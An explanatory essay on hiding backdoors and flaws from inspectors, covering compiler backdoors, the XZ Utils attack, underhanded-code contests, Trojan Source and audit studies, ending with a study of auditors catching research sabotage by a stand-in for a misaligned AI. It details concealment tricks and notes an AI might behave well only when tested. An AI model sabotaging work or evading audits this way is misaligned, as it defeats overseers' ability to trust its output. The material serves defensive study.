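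Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is very large and in everyday use, and a small Lisp compiler that somebody had deliberately corrupted. The first public use by others that he knows of was on GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for building other software. Its developers rebuilt it on three Linux systems with three major versions of GCC and got identical binaries. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, because the three systems had so much in common.

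A chip is harder to check because nobody has a cheap and reliable way to tell whether two chips are identical. In 2016, University of Michigan researchers showed that one employee at a chip factory could plant a backdoor in a processor. Wheeler cites related work in which as little as one logic gate was added. X-ray methods may eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its design.

### Builds that other people can repeat

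Wheeler's test requires that compiling the same source twice gives the same file, but often it doesn't. In Cox's experiment, two copies of the altered compiler at first differed by six bytes, because each binary included the name of its source file and he had used two different names. Binaries can also include the time of day, the folder they were built in and the user's name. In a *reproducible build*, the developers have removed these sources of variation, so anyone with the same source and tools gets exactly the same binary.

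Strangers can then check a published binary by building their own and comparing the two. This is a good defence against an attacker who has broken into the machine that makes the official release. In the SolarWinds attack, malware on the company's build system inserted a backdoor while the product was being compiled, and Wheeler argues that independent rebuilding would counter attacks of that kind. Cox and his colleagues have used the method to confirm one version of the Go tools that the Linux distribution Ubuntu ships, without using Ubuntu at all. But someone has to do the rebuilding. Cox estimated in 2023 that "approximately no one" checks that the binaries of open-source systems match their source. (The counterpart for an AI model would be to repeat its training run, which is much harder.)

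*Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping*, documentation from StageX, a project that builds software packages, describes a strict version of this check. At least two maintainers build each package separately, on hardware from different manufacturers, and the project publishes it only if their results match. Matching results don't rule out a hidden compiler backdoor, though the documentation suggests they do. If both maintainers start from the same copy of a compiler with a backdoor like Thompson's, their results will match and both will contain the backdoor.

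StageX addresses this by not starting from somebody else's compiler. Software is *bootstrappable* if people can build it without relying on any binary that they could not build from source themselves. In practice the chain of builds has to begin with some binary, so developers make that one small enough to check by hand. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced in 2023 that the Guix distribution could build more than 22,000 packages from a 357-byte program. Guix's starting binaries had once totaled about 250 megabytes. StageX now starts from 181 bytes.

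The program in both cases is called hex0, and it only turns text into bytes. It reads a file of two-character codes with comments beside them and writes one byte for each code. The code 58, for example, becomes the byte that tells the processor to fetch the number of arguments the user typed. Its own source code is written in this format, so an inspector can compare the commented text with the binary byte by byte. Guix counts the binary as source code for this reason.

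hex0 builds a slightly more convenient version of itself, which builds a better one, and after several more steps there is a simple C compiler. That compiles GNU Mes, which compiles a small compiler called TinyCC, which compiles an old version of GCC. StageX then goes through GCC 4.0.4, 4.7.4, 10.4.0 and 13.1.0, because the oldest can't compile the newest directly.

The trusted base is much larger than the smallest starting binary, which is 181 bytes. In 2023 Guix still used a 25-megabyte program to run the first steps, and it had not yet dealt with the Linux kernel, which controls the machine during all of them. Zakaria (2026), in *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel*, built a current C++ compiler from the 357-byte program and used it to compile two large code libraries, and all 236 tests passed. He also wrote a check that lists every program the build runs but did not itself build.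 It listed two, the 357-byte program and an ordinary system shell, which is far bigger.

Zakaria finished the work with the help of a language model, which is reasonable for a series of mechanical steps. But anyone who relies on the result has to read build scripts that an AI system partly wrote. More generally, bootstrapping removes places where a payload could hide outside the source code, but it leaves an enormous amount of source code to read.

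### XZ Utils

*Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2026) defines a software supply chain attack as "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery". In the best-known recent example, the compiler was uncompromised, but the attacker put the crucial part of the attack in a release file, where people reading the project's source code would not see it.

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools used across much of the Linux world. For years Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how somebody calling themselves Jia Tan sent in a first, harmless improvement in October 2021, then a second that fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. In 2022, people whom nobody has found elsewhere online began complaining that Collin worked too slowly and calling for a new maintainer. Collin replied that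 long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do. One complainer wrote that they were sorry about his health, but "the community desires more". By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.

The target was sshd, the program that lets people log in to a Linux machine remotely. Sshd doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified it to work with a system component that loads liblzma, the XZ compression library. Code in liblzma could therefore run inside sshd.

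In February 2024 Jia Tan added some test files to the project's public repository, where developers keep the source code and its history. Compression software needs damaged and unusual files for testing, and according to a note written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of them were made by hand and had no better source than the files themselves. Nobody could be expected to read them. Two of the new files contained most of the payload in disguised form. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, points out that version 5.6.0 didn't use them in any test.

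These files did nothing on their own. The instruction that unpacked them was in a build script that Jia Tan included in the release file, the package that distributions download and compile. That version of the script was not in the repository. Release files normally contain extra tool-generated build scripts, so one more did not look odd. Someone who read the whole repository would have found two unreadable test files and no code that ran them. Anyone who opened the script in the release file could have seen the altered line, but very few people read generated build scripts.

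The script also left the payload out in situations where somebody might be studying it. It added the payload only on 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux machines, with a particular compiler and linker, during the build of a Debian or Red Hat style package. A programmer who downloaded the release and compiled it in the ordinary way got a library without the payload.

Once installed, the payload ran more checks as sshd started. It stayed inactive if the program had an unexpected name or location, if certain debugging settings were on, or if it found a setting normally present when a person starts a program from a terminal. It also seemed to detect some debuggers. If all the checks passed, it replaced a function that sshd uses to check login keys, which let the attacker run any command on the machine without logging in.

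Andres Freund, a software developer who describes himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, found the xz backdoor while running small speed tests. Commenting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, he explained that he was trying to reduce other activity on the machine when he saw sshd using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts were failing immediately because the usernames were wrong. He used a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, and traced the activity to liblzma but not to a specific function. He then remembered an odd warning from Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, in his automated tests of the database PostgreSQL a few weeks earlier.

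A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds with the old one. When Freund first started sshd by hand, the delay disappeared because the payload stopped itself. He worked out which conditions it needed to run, recreated them, and compared detailed records of the processor's activity with the payload active and inactive.

Other people had come close to discovering or stopping the attack. Testers of Red Hat's distributions began to see the Valgrind errors on 4 March. Jia Tan published a fake fix as a distraction, and the next day replaced the two test files with corrected ones, saying that the originals had used random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed. On 5 March the developers of the component that linked sshd to liblzma accepted a change that would have broken the attack in future versions, apparently just to reduce the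 number of libraries the component loaded. Freund reported his discovery privately on 28 March and publicly the next day, when the altered versions had reached mostly pre-release systems.

Flaws in the attackers' work drew attention to both Thompson's backdoor and the xz backdoor. Freund noticed the delay because the xz payload searched memory slowly, and the Valgrind errors came from a wrong assumption about the program's memory layout. A more patient attacker could have measured and removed these side effects.

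A reproducible build would not have caught the XZ attack, because anyone who rebuilt the Debian package from the release file would have got the same altered library. Wheeler's test would not have caught it either, because the compiler worked correctly. Comparing the release file with the repository would have shown the altered script, but only among many legitimate differences, so the inspector would have had to regenerate the other scripts and compare those too. Building directly from the repository avoids the problem, because the payload is never extracted from the repository's test files. Arch Linux switched to this method for XZ on the day that Freund privately warned other distributions.

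### Ten years of reading Huawei's code

The British government had a bigger budget for this problem and far more cooperation from the producer. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telephone networks. Huawei owns the centre, but its roughly 40 staff need the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. A board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre oversees it, and outside auditors check each year that it works independently of Huawei's headquarters.

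In 2019 the centre evaluated 42 products and four complete network installations. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* praised the analysts as world-class, but the board could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks because of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. The board had also seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its own plan to fix them. Its *Annual Report 2021* found progress on particular problems but no overall improvement towards the quality that the government expected.

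These findings concern careless engineering and don't settle whether anyone planted a backdoor, partly because malicious code that is visible in the source can look just like an innocent mistake. The analysts kept finding many mistakes. An earlier report, quoted in Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*, mentions "a significant number of point vulnerabilities" as well as wider problems of design and process. An attacker who knew about one of those vulnerabilities might not need a backdoor.

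The analysts also had trouble connecting the source code they read with the equipment in use. According to a board report quoted in IT Pro's *UK gov*, the government intended every product in British networks to have a repeatable build, and the centre to routinely show that the installed binary matched one built from the source it held. The centre could not yet do this routinely. Huawei had made some of the necessary engineering changes, but had not yet made them part of its normal development process.

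In 2019 the centre wrote five reports on this matching, which it calls binary equivalence. In its report on 2020, ten years after the centre opened, the board still listed it among the problems Huawei was working on, with progress "in line with expectations". Volunteers had meanwhile made thousands of open-source packages reproducible, but they could change the code and build tools themselves, while the analysts in Banbury depended on Huawei to do so. A government that negotiates access to a supplier's source code should therefore also ask for a build that its own inspectors can repeat, and should install only binaries that match it.

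## What can be hidden in code that a person reads line by line?

In November 2003 somebody apparently broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux kernel's source code and added two lines. They looked like an error check in wait4, a function that lets one program wait for another to finish. Unlike the XZ payload, this backdoor was entirely in the source code, in ordinary characters that any reviewer could read. The part that mattered was

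`current->uid = 0` instead of `current->uid == 0`

In C, two equals signs compare values and a single one sets a value. The number here identifies the user for whom a program is running, and 0 means the administrator, who can do anything on the machine. With a single equals sign, the line in the file made the user the administrator instead of checking whether they were. The only trigger was a program's call to wait4 with an odd combination of two options. C treats the result of setting something to 0 as "false", so the program then skipped the error code and carried on as normal.

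The kernel's developers kept their master copy in BitKeeper, and the server held a duplicate for people who preferred another tool, CVS. A nightly job run by Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, compared the duplicate with his own copy and flagged the file. In the thread he started, *BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003) told the kernel's mailing list that the discrepancy was "not a big deal". When somebody asked what the lines were, he posted them. Twenty-five minutes later another reader, Chad Kitching, pointed out that they looked like a backdoor. "Good eyes, I missed that," McVoy replied. He had missed it even though there were only two lines and he already knew that nobody had approved them.

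Boucher and Anderson cite this in *Trojan Source* as a case where experienced developers saw the flaw. But McVoy's comparison would have flagged any change, even a harmless one, and people worked out what the lines did only after a program had shown them where to look.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, said the change could not have reached an official release from the duplicate, because he took changes only by email or through BitKeeper. McVoy was less sure, because a developer working from the duplicate might have emailed in a patch that included the two lines. Ten years later, nobody knew who had written the lines, according to *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton.

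### Contests in misleading code

Programmers have competed at writing code that hides its misbehaviour from readers since 2004, when Daniel Horn started *The Obfuscated V contest*. Entrants wrote programs that appeared to count votes correctly but favoured one presidential candidate, either always or only on 2 November, the day of that year's US election.

Horn's contest inspired the Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University ran eight times between 2005 and 2015. In *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (XcottCraver, 2014), he explained that short, readable programs earned more points because hiding a flaw in them is more impressive. Entries also earned more points if the flaw still looked innocent in an editor that colours the different parts of the code, or if it could pass for an honest mistake once found.

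Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest had to write software that helps one country confirm that another is destroying real nuclear warheads (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*). The software also had to contain a hidden flaw that let the second country pass off fakes. In an example from The Register (2016), a country presents 50 nuclear warheads and 900 conventional ones. The program reports nuclear material in all of them, so everyone believes the country has given up 950 nuclear warheads.

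In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Wheeler (2020) examined 40 entries to the Obfuscated V contest, which he had entered himself. Many relied on the same few tricks. Nine misused macros, which in C replace one piece of text with another before compilation. Seven depended on confusing letters with digits, and five on reading or writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Two hid live code in what looked like a comment, and two used = in place of ==. The entries look innocent partly because honest C programmers make many of the same mistakes.

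Knowing that a program was malicious didn't always help people find the trick. In four cases, Wheeler found that the organiser's published explanation was wrong or misleading, or that the code for the attack was missing. In one of them, the organiser attributed the attack to a swap between the letter O and a zero. The program did contain such a swap, but it miscounted votes because of a misused arithmetic operator on other lines.

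### What the tricks exploit

The simplest tricks rely on how the code looks. In Craver's own 2004 entry, a line that seemed to add the number 1 to a total instead added a variable named with the letter l, which became 104 on election day. Another entrant ended a long comment early and laid out the live code after it to look like more of the comment.

Comments also affect which code people read. In a JavaScript contest, more than one entrant added a comment linking to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Wheeler quotes the winner announcement, whose writer was used to seeing such links explain unusual code and found code easier to skip when it had a good comment above it.

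A reader can also see every character correctly but misunderstand what the code does. One Python example uses two slashes, which mean division in Python but begin a comment in several other languages. It therefore works best on reviewers who know more than one language. Wheeler opened it in an editor that colours comments differently from code and did not notice the difference in colour.

The website of the Underhanded C Contest describes a trick from 2015 that uses NaN, short for "not a number", the value a computer gives for results such as the square root of −1. Any test of whether NaN is less than something returns false. A program that reports "no match" if a score is below a threshold and "match" otherwise will therefore report a match when the score is NaN. The entrant only needs a plausible reason to include a division or a square root that produces NaN for some unusual input.

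In the 2013 contest, Gaëtan Leurent wrote a safety check that is visible in the source but missing from the compiled program. The task was to calculate how closely two members of a social network are connected, and the malicious aim was to appear close to strangers. Leurent's program turned each username into a number, took its absolute value, reduced that to the range 0 to 150, and then checked that the result was in that range. A 32-bit integer can be as low as −2,147,483,648 but only as high as 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart, and its absolute value often comes out negative. The rules of C allow a compiler to assume that this never happens, so an optimising compiler deletes the check as unnecessary. A member with the right username then gets the number −2, which makes the program write a 1 over the distance it is calculating.

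Linus Åkesson won the 2015 Underhanded C Contest with a program whose files look correct when read separately. As The Register explains, one type of number takes up four bytes in one file and eight in another, because a single line, with a comment about precision, changes the size only in files that include it. One file passes a list of eight-byte numbers to a function written for four-byte ones. The function reads each number as two, and every other value comes out as 0. To notice this, a reviewer has to remember the line while reading a file that doesn't include it, and know the default size there.

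John Meacham won the 2008 Underhanded C Contest by exploiting a vague understanding of what the program had to do. The task was to block out rectangles in an image, as an official might before releasing a scanned document. Meacham chose a format that stores the brightness of each dot as ordinary digits, and his program replaced every digit inside the rectangle with a 0. A dark dot stored as 7 became 0, and a bright one stored as 230 became 000. Both appear black, but anyone who opens the file as text can tell from the number of zeros which parts were bright. The program would still meet a *specification* (a precise statement of what an artefact must and must not do) that asked only for the rectangle to look black.

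### Text that the compiler reads differently

Boucher and Anderson found a way to show a reviewer different code from what the compiler reads. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters that change the direction of display, because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. Placed around the letters a, b and c, these characters can make a screen show c, b, a, while the compiler still reads a, b, c. Most programming languages reject such characters in the middle of an instruction but ignore the contents of comments. Boucher and Anderson put them in comments and quoted text, and arranged them so that the displayed line was still sensible code.

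In one of their Python examples, a function appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. On the screen, the word "return" seems to be part of a comment. In the order the characters are stored, the comment ends just before "return", so Python runs it and exits the function before subtracting anything, leaving Alice with 100.

The attack worked in all twelve languages tested, including C, Java and Rust. A second attack uses look-alike letters. The Latin H and a Cyrillic letter look the same in most fonts, so a program can contain two different functions that both seem to be called sayHello. An attacker could write a look-alike of a function that processes passwords and have it leak each password before processing it as usual.

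Starting in July 2021, Boucher and Anderson warned 19 companies and projects, and gave them 99 days before publication. Nine committed to a fix. GitHub now shows a warning on files with direction-changing characters, and Visual Studio Code marks those characters and possible look-alikes. The Rust compiler rejects direction-changing characters, and GCC warns about their misuse by default. The Java team declined to act because it considered this a problem for code editors.

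GitHub also searched more than a billion changes published between January and mid-October 2021 and found 7,444 with the suspicious pattern. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms. The rest included similar techniques, for example in JavaScript deliberately made hard to read, but Boucher and Anderson report no confirmed attack among them.

Attackers have since used invisible characters in a cruder way. GlassWorm, malware that the firm Koi Security discovered in October 2025, spread through add-ons for Visual Studio Code. Its makers encoded the payload as a long run of invisible characters, which looked like empty space in an editor. A short piece of visible code decoded the payload and ran it. Attackers were still using this method in public GitHub repositories in March 2026. The characters don't reorder text, so a check that looks only for Trojan Source's reordering characters would miss them.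 A rule that source files may contain only unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation would stop both attacks. Wheeler suggested such a rule in 2020, but it would inconvenience anyone who writes comments in Greek or Chinese.

### Was it deliberate?

Åkesson's *Faking Fissile Material* describes the contest as a search for covert behaviour that the programmer can plausibly explain away as a bug. A planted flaw can be identical to an honest mistake, character for character, in which case a reader can't tell from the flaw itself whether it was deliberate.

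Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that a contributor is hostile. A hostile contributor would have a 90% chance of leaving a serious memory flaw in the code, and an honest one writing the same amount of C would have a 30% chance. If the inspector finds such a flaw, the chance that the contributor is hostile becomes (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3), or about 3%. An accusation would almost certainly be unfair, so a hostile contributor can pass the flaw off as a mistake and try again later.

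A patient attacker has good reason to plant a flaw instead of a payload like the one in XZ Utils, because a flaw can be explained as a mistake and that payload could not. The disadvantage is that an honest programmer may fix the flaw by accident, or another attacker may find it.

Evidence that a flaw was intentional usually has to come from outside the flaw. In 2003 it came mostly from how the lines were added. There was no record of their approval, and they were attributed to a developer, David Miller, who denied writing them. The surrounding code also suggested intent. Correcting = to == produces an error check that has no effect, because the next line of the function overwrites the error code. It is hard to see why an honest programmer would have written such a check. This test would not expose the best contest entries, because they do something useful once corrected.

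If the producer is an AI system, inspectors can run it repeatedly under different circumstances to see whether the flaw appears mainly where it would help an attacker. However, a producer that recognised the test could behave well during it.

### What Wheeler's countermeasures catch

Wheeler assessed five countermeasures against the 40 voting programs. The first is to run each program under a tool that checks for memory errors. The second is to allow macros only where nothing else will do, and the third is to ban names in which l could be mistaken for 1 or O for 0. The fourth is to reformat the code so that no comment can end in the middle of a line, then read it in an editor that colours comments. The fifth is to turn on a long list of compiler warnings.

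Together, these caught 30 of the 40 programs. The compiler should have caught another, but its check for misleading indentation had a bug. Wheeler judged that six more would look suspicious to a human reviewer. The other three were neither detectable nor suspicious. One of them tested whether a vote was "n" or "n" instead of "n" or "N".

This is encouraging, but the 75% is probably too high for a serious attacker. Wheeler acknowledges that he chose the countermeasures after seeing the programs. He also estimated what the memory tool would catch without running it on every entry. Entrants in the 2004 contest weren't asked to get past these tools, whereas a serious attacker could test the code against them first. Wheeler's answer is to keep the details of some countermeasures secret, which may work against outsiders but not against an AI system that helped write them.

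GCC can warn about a single = in a condition, but this warning would not have caught the 2003 backdoor. GCC doesn't give the warning if the programmer has put parentheses around the assignment to show that it is deliberate, and the kernel line had those parentheses. One developer in the thread saw them as a way to avoid the warning, though C requires them in that position anyway.

Visual tricks are the easiest to remove, because a program can find every invisible character and every variable named l, which looks like the digit 1. Tricks that depend on knowledge of the language are harder to remove, but changing the language can prevent many of them. For example, a memory-safe language prevents buffer overflows. Solidity is a language for programs that run on blockchains, and its developers used the entries to a 2017 Solidity contest to improve their tools. Many entrants had given their own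 variables the names of built-in ones, and the compiler now warns about this.

Åkesson's program would probably get past all five countermeasures. It needs no macro and no confusing letters, the function never reads outside the list, and the compiler normally checks one file at a time. Wheeler's longer list also has a rule against reusing the names of standard library features, which would catch it.

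None of these countermeasures catches a flaw in the specification, because none of them checks whether the specification is right. Meacham's method of blocking out a rectangle needs no memory error or misleading name, and a test of whether the rectangle looks black will pass. Even a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification would succeed. Many winners of a similar contest in cryptography exploited weaknesses in the mathematical method, and Wheeler left those entries out of his measurements. He recommends that specialists review such code in depth.

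A better specification would have exposed Meacham's program. It could require that two images which differ only inside the rectangle produce identical files. A computer can test this in seconds without anyone reading the code, and the program would fail whenever one image had a bright dot where the other had a dark one. But whoever writes the specification has to realise beforehand that a file can contain information the picture doesn't show.

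## How often do auditors find flaws planted to be missed?

In the easiest experiment so far, auditors found roughly four in five of the planted flaws. In the hardest, they fully identified about one in six. (An auditor here is an inspector whose answers can be checked because the experimenter knows where the flaws are.) The artefacts ranged from about 140 lines of code to a whole research project, and some auditors knew far more than others about what they were looking for. These differences, and how hard the saboteur tried, probably explain much of the gap.

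### Voting programs

Ka-Ping Yee wrote Pvote, a voting program of 460 lines of Python, to be as easy to review as possible. Yee and David Wagner then used it to study how well code review works. Yee planted a bug in the program and gave it to reviewers. Wagner described the conditions in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). The reviewers knew that a particular region of 100 lines contained at least one bug. They had a document explaining why the original program should be secure, and they could question the people who had planted the bug.

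Yee warned the reviewers to treat the team as adversaries who might lie. To save time, the team promised truthful answers to any question the reviewers could have settled mechanically, such as how a feature of Python works. The planted bug would survive the usual test before an election, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals.

This tests whether people can locate a flaw they know is there. An inspector of a real artefact doesn't know whether there is one, and has to decide at some point that there is nothing left to find. The Pvote bug was also added afterwards to a program designed to be secure, whereas the contest entrants designed their whole programs around the trick. Wagner later rebuilt the altered version and published it so that other programmers could try to find the bug.

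In an exercise called Hack-a-Vote, students on Dan Wallach's computer security course at Rice University planted flaws in a voting program and looked for flaws planted by their classmates. In the 2003 class, teams of two spent two weeks rigging the program, which was about 2,000 lines of Java. Each team then had a week to audit two other teams' versions. The students knew the clean program but were on their honour not to compare those versions with it, since that would have shown every change at once.

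For every version but one, at least one of its two auditing teams found all the planted flaws. About two thirds of the flaws were found by both teams, so the average team must have found a little over 80%. The flaw that both teams missed was a start-up option that cut a voting terminal off from the console that checks voters' PINs. Another flaw was counted as found although the auditors only noticed the altered code and didn't work out that it could remove a candidate from the count.

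These auditors had big advantages. The program was short, clean and well commented, and they had just spent two weeks thinking about where to hide something in it. Their opponents were classmates who weren't allowed to rewrite large parts of it. But none of the auditors could work on the audit full time.

Wallach was still running the exercise five years later, and reported in Rice University's *Hack-a-vote* (2008) that students "will often, but not always, find the hacks". He saw little reason to believe that certification of real voting machines would catch similar hacks, because their software was much larger and more complex. One manufacturer's program had more than 50,000 lines, 25 times as many as the students had to read.

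### What a warning changes

Code reviewers usually look for mistakes in general. Studies of ordinary flaws give an idea of how much reviewers miss even when nobody has tried to disguise them.

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, all of common types, and no developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some of those who seemed better at reviewing were partly just more willing to report a problem.

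Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, measured the effect of warning reviewers. They asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The instructions did not mention security. Each participant received one of two versions, both of which failed to check something a user had typed.

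In one version, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so a user could type part of a command and have the database carry it out. This is a textbook flaw called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted negative numbers, so an employee who bought a negative number of extra vacation days would receive money instead of paying it.

Of the 80 people who were given the textbook flaw, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 who were given the negative-number flaw (21%) found it, though it takes less specialist knowledge to understand. The detection rate was therefore about three times as high for the textbook flaw. Braz and colleagues describe that flaw as seven times more likely to be found, but their figure is a ratio of odds.

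The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. After this second look, 65 of 80 participants (81%) had found the textbook flaw and 21 of 66 (32%) had found the negative-number flaw. Many of those who succeeded on the second attempt said they had first been checking whether the code was correct or well written and had not been thinking about attackers. But 45 people still missed the negative-number flaw, even though they had the relevant lines in front of them and knew something was wrong.

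Eight people said they missed the vulnerability because they mistook a different bug for it. The researchers had planted that bug too, to check that participants were making an effort. A saboteur could presumably plant such a bug as a decoy, although in this experiment there was no significant relationship between finding the ordinary bug and finding the vulnerability.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 150 participants, compared different instructions from the start. Reviewers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect the vulnerabilities than those given no special instructions (this figure, too, is probably a ratio of odds). Giving them a security checklist as well made no significant further difference, even when the researchers had tailored a short one to the code and its vulnerabilities.

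Someone inspecting the work of a possibly compromised producer is already thinking about attackers, so the results from reviewers who had been warned are more relevant. Even these results probably overstate how often reviewers would find a planted flaw, because the warning helped most with a flaw they had seen before, and a saboteur who knows which flaws are familiar will choose a different one.

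### Sabotaged research projects

Research is harder to audit than code because every line of a program can be correct while the experiment it runs is misleading. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether auditors could tell honest projects from sabotaged ones. A human researcher stood in for a misaligned AI system in the study, which came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

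The researcher received ten new questions, such as whether telling a model to adopt another model's identity changes its behaviour. The researcher ran an honest project on each question and wrote a report, then repeated nine of the projects, aiming to make the main conclusion wrong. Three of the nine had two sabotaged versions, so there were 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones. Three AI models compared each sabotaged report with the honest report on the same question and judged that the conclusions differed substantially in all 12 cases.

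The sabotage included poor experimental designs, unsuitable settings and missing comparisons. In one project, the researcher never tested the version of a method that worked and reported that the method failed. Shenoy and colleagues counted 33 acts of sabotage across the 12 projects. They classed 17 as major, meaning an auditor would have to correct them to get the main conclusion right, and 16 as minor.

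Twenty-five people with varying experience of machine learning and AI safety carried out 104 audits, three to six per project. They knew that about half the projects contained sabotage. They had the report, the code, the results and a log of the researcher's commands and file changes. They could rerun anything, with no limit on computing costs, and use any AI agent released by 1 June 2026. For 93 of the audits, they also received two reports on the same project by Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model acting as an auditor. They had 90 minutes for each audit, not counting time spent writing or waiting for experiments and agents to finish. At the end, they gave a probability that the project was sabotaged and five specific guesses at how.

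Shenoy and colleagues summarise the auditors' probabilities with AUROC, the chance that an auditor rates a random sabotaged project as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, which is consistent both with guessing and with auditors like these being moderately useful. The median probability of sabotage they gave was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. An auditor who answered 50% every time would have been slightly more accurate by the usual measure, squared error.

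The auditors had 155 chances to identify an act of sabotage, counting each act once for every person who audited that project. They fully identified it in 27 cases (17%), partly identified it in 14, and missed it in the other 114. A full identification had to describe the sabotage precisely enough that the proposed fix would solve the problem. Sixteen of the 33 acts were not even partly identified by anyone, and nine of the 17 major acts were not fully identified by anyone.

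Finding one flaw did not lead auditors to the rest. In one project, four of the five auditors fully identified a major act of sabotage and the fifth partly did, but none noticed the other two major acts. An engineering team that corrected only that flaw could easily have accepted a conclusion that was still wrong.

Some auditors also found the planted flaw but doubted that it was sabotage. One correctly identified the major flaw in a project, yet put the chance of sabotage below 50%. This may be reasonable, because honest projects also contain bugs, dead ends and questionable choices, and the study deliberately left such mistakes in.

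The auditors' average suspicion also had almost no relationship with how far the sabotaged report departed from the honest one (a correlation of 0.10 across the 12 projects).

### More time or more people

Auditors recorded their views after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.56 to 0.59, but the interval for the overall change runs from −0.13 to 0.24, which includes zero. The number of flaws they fully identified rose from 22 at 30 minutes to 27 at 90 minutes, but only 13 of the original 22 were still fully identified at the end.

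Adding people helped more than giving one person more time. Shenoy and colleagues score each audit by giving full credit for each act of sabotage it fully identified and half credit for each it partly identified. A single human audit scored 21.9% on average. Taking the better of two auditors' answers for each flaw raised the score to 33.9%, and taking the best answer from all three to six audits raised it to 47.0%. For major sabotage, three people's half-hour reports combined scored 39.0%, while one person's 90-minute report scored 25.2%.

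The Hack-a-Vote classes also support this, since a second team caught nearly everything the first had missed. When auditors overlook different things, a laboratory with six hours to spend on a project would probably do better to divide them among several people working separately than to give them all to one person. They would need to write down their findings before talking to each other, or they may all end up examining the same part.

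But the combined scores assume that somebody can pick out the right answers. Six auditors with five guesses each would produce 30 suggestions. In audits of the sabotaged projects, 195 of the 259 suggestions for which auditors recorded their confidence matched no planted flaw. Confidence was a poor guide to which suggestions matched, with a median of 30% for those that did and 20% for those that didn't. Some of the unmatched suggestions may have been useful corrections to unintentional mistakes, but someone would have to rerun the experiment with each proposed fix to find out. That may be practical for a single important result, but not for everything a laboratory produces.

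The effect of size is unclear. Among the sabotaged projects, the number of major flaws the auditors found had little relation to the budget or the amount of stored data. The auditors did somewhat better on projects with more logged file changes, perhaps because a longer history gave them more evidence, but with 12 projects this could easily be chance. Comparing experiments is no more reliable. Most reviewers of 140 lines missed a negative number even after a warning, while the students who read 2,000 lines found most of the flaws. However, the students already knew the clean program and had just rigged it themselves.

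### AI auditors

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same projects to nine AI models, each of which audited every project twice with different instructions. The models couldn't run experiments, but the three strongest scored higher than the human auditors on both measures.

| Auditor | AUROC | Difference from humans (95% interval) | Identification score | Difference from humans, in points (95% interval) |
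|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI help | 0.59 | | 21.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 0.15 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 32.6% | 10.6 (−0.7 to 21.4) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.33) | 37.1% | 15.2 (−2.3 to 31.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 0.06 (−0.16 to 0.26) | 31.8% | 9.9 (−3.2 to 21.7) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, because all of the intervals include zero. The intervals for identification only just include it, so the models probably are better than these auditors at working out what went wrong. It is less certain that they are better at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. The full identification rate was 31.8% for Fable 5.1 and 25.8% for Astra, so even the best auditor in the study missed most of the sabotage or diagnosed it incompletely.

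The human and AI auditors worked under different conditions, most of which favoured the humans. The humans could run experiments, and after each audit they learned whether they had been right. But they had to use models released by June, which excluded Astra and Fable 5.1. The team had also developed the AI auditors' instructions on four of the ten questions. Without those four, the human AUROC falls to 0.51, while Astra's stays at 0.75 and Fable 5.1's rises to 0.79, so the instructions probably do not explain the models' lead.

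The human auditors seem to have made poor use of their AI help. On major sabotage, a single Opus 4.8 audit supplied to them scored 27.9% on average, and the better answers from the two audits together scored 38.2%. People who had both audits and every other tool scored 26.5%. They must have rejected or overlooked correct explanations, which is understandable given how many wrong ones came with them. The same could happen in any process where a person makes the final decision on a model's list of problems.

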